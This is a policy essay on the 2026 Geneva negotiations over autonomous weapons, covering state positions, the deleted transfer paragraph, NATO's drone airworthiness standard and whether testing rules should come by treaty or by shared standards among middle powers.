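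That would be a lot of work for a middle power, but the looser wording may suit the way such states buy weapons. An army might get its munitions from one country and its targeting software from another. If neither product could select and attack a target alone, each seller could truthfully say it had not sold an autonomous weapon. The buyer would have created one by connecting them, and only the buyer could test the combined system.

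Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text at the end. In August, the ICRC had urged governments to keep the requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The testing clause seems to have survived, but without those four requirements it is less clear what the tests should show. Another small change had a similar effect. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch decided on 3 September that nobody could ensure that people understood a weapon, only that they could understand it. A seller could arguably meet that standard by supplying a good manual, even if nobody read it.

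The deleted paragraph on making and selling weapons was the only part of the December draft that dealt directly with the spread of autonomous weapons. Under it, states would have refrained from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any autonomous weapon that could not be used in compliance with the law, except for a few kept for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and said it could return in later negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an enemy with imported drones, regretted that the new draft did not address the risks of transferring such weapons or of their ending up in the wrong hands.

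The lost ban would have stopped few sales, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, such as in an empty desert or at sea. It would not have required sellers to hand over trial results, but it would have given governments a place to add that requirement.

The Red Cross's two main proposals, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, were also missing. The Red Cross argued that weapons designed to attack people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, as other weapons have. Police may use deadly force only as a last resort, and software that recognises human shapes can't judge whether other options have run out. Most states in the talks treat policing as outside the convention, which deals with armed conflict, so a Geneva treaty may never cover police use of these weapons.

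Turkey joined the consensus, but its delegate first read out a list of understandings, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Turkey took "must" throughout the text to describe duties that states already had, and it read legal reviews the same way. It also understood that a weapon could act autonomously within limits a person had authorised beforehand, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. This is an example of what Acharya calls pruning, done publicly and paragraph by paragraph, since Turkey accepted nearly all of the wording while reserving the right to change nothing in response.

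### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. They can act only by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A legally binding protocol to the convention |
| Red Cross | Binding rules within a year, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
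| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument", without insisting on a binding protocol |
| Britain | A new mandate that keeps the consensus; reportedly resisted binding rules |
| Japan, Israel, South Korea, Turkey | Reportedly resisted binding rules |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines, after five more years of talks |
| Russia | No new restrictions, because existing law is enough |

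The word "reportedly" is used for Britain and the four states below it because the claim comes from two unnamed EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The claim agrees with what Turkey had said openly in September. Britain's public statement to the preparatory meeting that month neither supported nor ruled out a treaty.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The others carried on informally. Shortly before dawn on 21 November they agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument under international humanitarian law. The governments put off deciding whether it would be binding. States that wanted a treaty, such as Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, gave way in the last hours because they feared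 leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate diluted, according to JURIST. Both views are reasonable. The new mandate calls for an instrument, whereas the previous one called for elements of one. But Austria had warned in September that another round of talks without a commitment to negotiate would not settle the open disputes, and the new mandate doesn't specify what will happen if Russia still objects in 2028.

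Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. They are partly right, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. A drone attack on a civilian bus, for example, is illegal without a new treaty. But existing law does much less to regulate weapons before they are used. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, Turkey, India or Pakistan, and no rule specifies how many trials are enough or what error rate is too high. The September text doesn't specify these things either, so turning it into a treaty as it stands would not fill the gap.

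Russia also told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria wants to avoid this because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The evidence from Libya and Ukraine justifies Austria's concern, because a promise that an operator decides could mean very different things there.

The treaty's supporters could take it from Geneva to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 166 votes in favour, according to Creutz. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Iran and Israel were among those abstaining. A later resolution, 80/57, called for completing the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations".

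The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted by this route. It requires exporters to assess whether their weapons might be used for war crimes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. More than 110 states have joined, including China, which abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020. Russia, India, Iran and Pakistan are still outside, and Turkey and the United States signed without ratifying. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted in the same way would probably lack many of the same states at first, including several of the middle powers most likely to sell or use the weapons.

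### A standard that did travel with the aircraft

NATO's airworthiness rules for drones show that evidence of safety can spread along with the hardware. STANAG 4671, published in 2009, covers fixed-wing military drones of between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes that regularly share the sky with other aircraft. It is based on European rules for light civil aeroplanes. The maker has to show that the structure, engine, control link and ground station are safe, and that catastrophic failures should happen no more than about once in a million flight hours.

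In 2013 Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on an American design, after spending more than €500 million, because certifying it to fly in European airspace might have cost about as much again. The American company General Atomics learned from this and designed its SkyGuardian to meet a NATO safety standard from the start. Britain's military aviation authority certified the British version, the Protector, in 2025. Canada and Denmark have ordered the same design. So has India, which isn't in NATO and hasn't signed any agreement to follow the standard.

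The airworthiness standard spread for practical rather than moral reasons. An aviation authority can ground an uncertified drone. The drones fly over the buyer's own citizens, who would complain if one fell on a school. The maker also benefits because it can show much of the same evidence to every customer.

The people at risk from targeting software usually live in another country or on the other side of a front line, so they can't vote out the minister who bought the drone. Most armies don't need approval from a regulator like an aviation authority before using a weapon, only a legal review that many states don't seem to carry out.

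Airworthiness is also easier to demonstrate than the reliability of software that recognises vehicles. Flight testing alone would take about three million hours without a catastrophic failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen no more than once in a million hours. A hundred drones each flying 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years. Engineers avoid this by measuring how often each part fails and calculating how likely the failures are to combine. That works because an engine wears out in much the same way over Denmark as over Canada. The recognition software has no parts that can be tested separately in this way, and its errors depend on the scene, which an enemy can change on purpose.

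STANAG 4671 does not cover weapons release, crew training, or flight that the crew can't predict. A drone could therefore be certified as airworthy even if nobody has measured how often its software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

Still, some of the incentives could be copied. A defence ministry can refuse to pay until the maker supplies false-alarm rates, just as an aviation authority can refuse a permit. SIPRI made a related argument in March 2026 at a side event to the Geneva talks, listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. When governments buy a weapon, they specify how people and machines will share the work, and lawyers and testers check the result. The Polish and Australian governments could make payment conditional on false-alarm rates in their next contracts without waiting for a treaty.

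### Practical cooperation or a treaty

Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should keep REAIM going without the great powers, and that its organisers should not worry much about whether Washington and Beijing attend. Armies are adopting AI now and want to know how to use it safely, while UN talks move at a "glacial pace" and risk losing touch with what armies are doing. REAIM could help governments learn from one another and take over some of the training and advice the United States used to offer through its Political Declaration.

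This approach has the advantage of asking armies to do things they partly want to do already. No commander wants a weapon that attacks his own trucks or stops working in the rain, so officers have reason to share test methods. They have less reason to count the civilians a weapon kills by mistake. After three REAIM summits, no government is known to have published test results for an autonomous weapon as a result of endorsing a summit document.

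Campaigners want law because voluntary promises are easy to drop. In its statement *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked the Geneva experts to treat testing, review and training as legal requirements instead of extras that states "should" add to their obligations. Recent events support the campaigners. The Pentagon cut its testing office on one man's order, and a Ukrainian minister could lift the ban on fully autonomous attacks the same way. Leaving a treaty usually takes months of notice and often a vote in parliament, as it did in Poland. Law is also the only plausible way to ban weapons that hunt people, since an army short of soldiers won't give them up while its enemy keeps them.

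But a treaty would arrive late. The experts will report in 2028, and a protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took about three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a binding protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect around 2031, when Poland and the UAE will probably already have their weapons. It would bind only the states that accepted it, and Iran, whose drone design has spread further than any other, doesn't belong to the convention.

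A rule can sometimes change behaviour before it takes effect, as the treaty's defenders would say. In the 1990s, the UN General Assembly and the campaign against mines made exporting mines disreputable even for some states that never joined the ban. But it is much harder to shame a government for a software update, which is harder to recognise than a mine.

Blanchard and Goussac point out that the public debate makes it look as if states must choose for or against a binding treaty, when their positions are more varied. A treaty could set out who may not be targeted and require tests. It is unlikely to specify details such as how many trials to run in snow, because 128 governments would never agree on them and they would soon be out of date. A smaller group of states could write those detailed standards, much as NATO wrote its airworthiness rules, and its members could require the weapons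 they buy to meet them.

REAIM's 35 signatories would be a good group to start a shared testing standard. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea make weapons, and Ukraine has more footage of modern combat than any of them. Together they could agree on a minimum set of test scenes, including civilian traffic, and a standard way to report false alarms. A company that met the standard could advertise this to buyers in Poland or the UAE. Companies from countries outside the group, such as Baykar and STM, would then have a commercial reason to follow the standard, which the current Geneva text does not give them.

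The paragraph on transfers could also return to the Geneva text in a more useful form. It could require sellers to tell buyers how often the software attacks the wrong target, and under what conditions they measured this, instead of banning the sale of weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Turkey has refused to share source code and training data, but a false-alarm rate is neither, so that objection would not apply.
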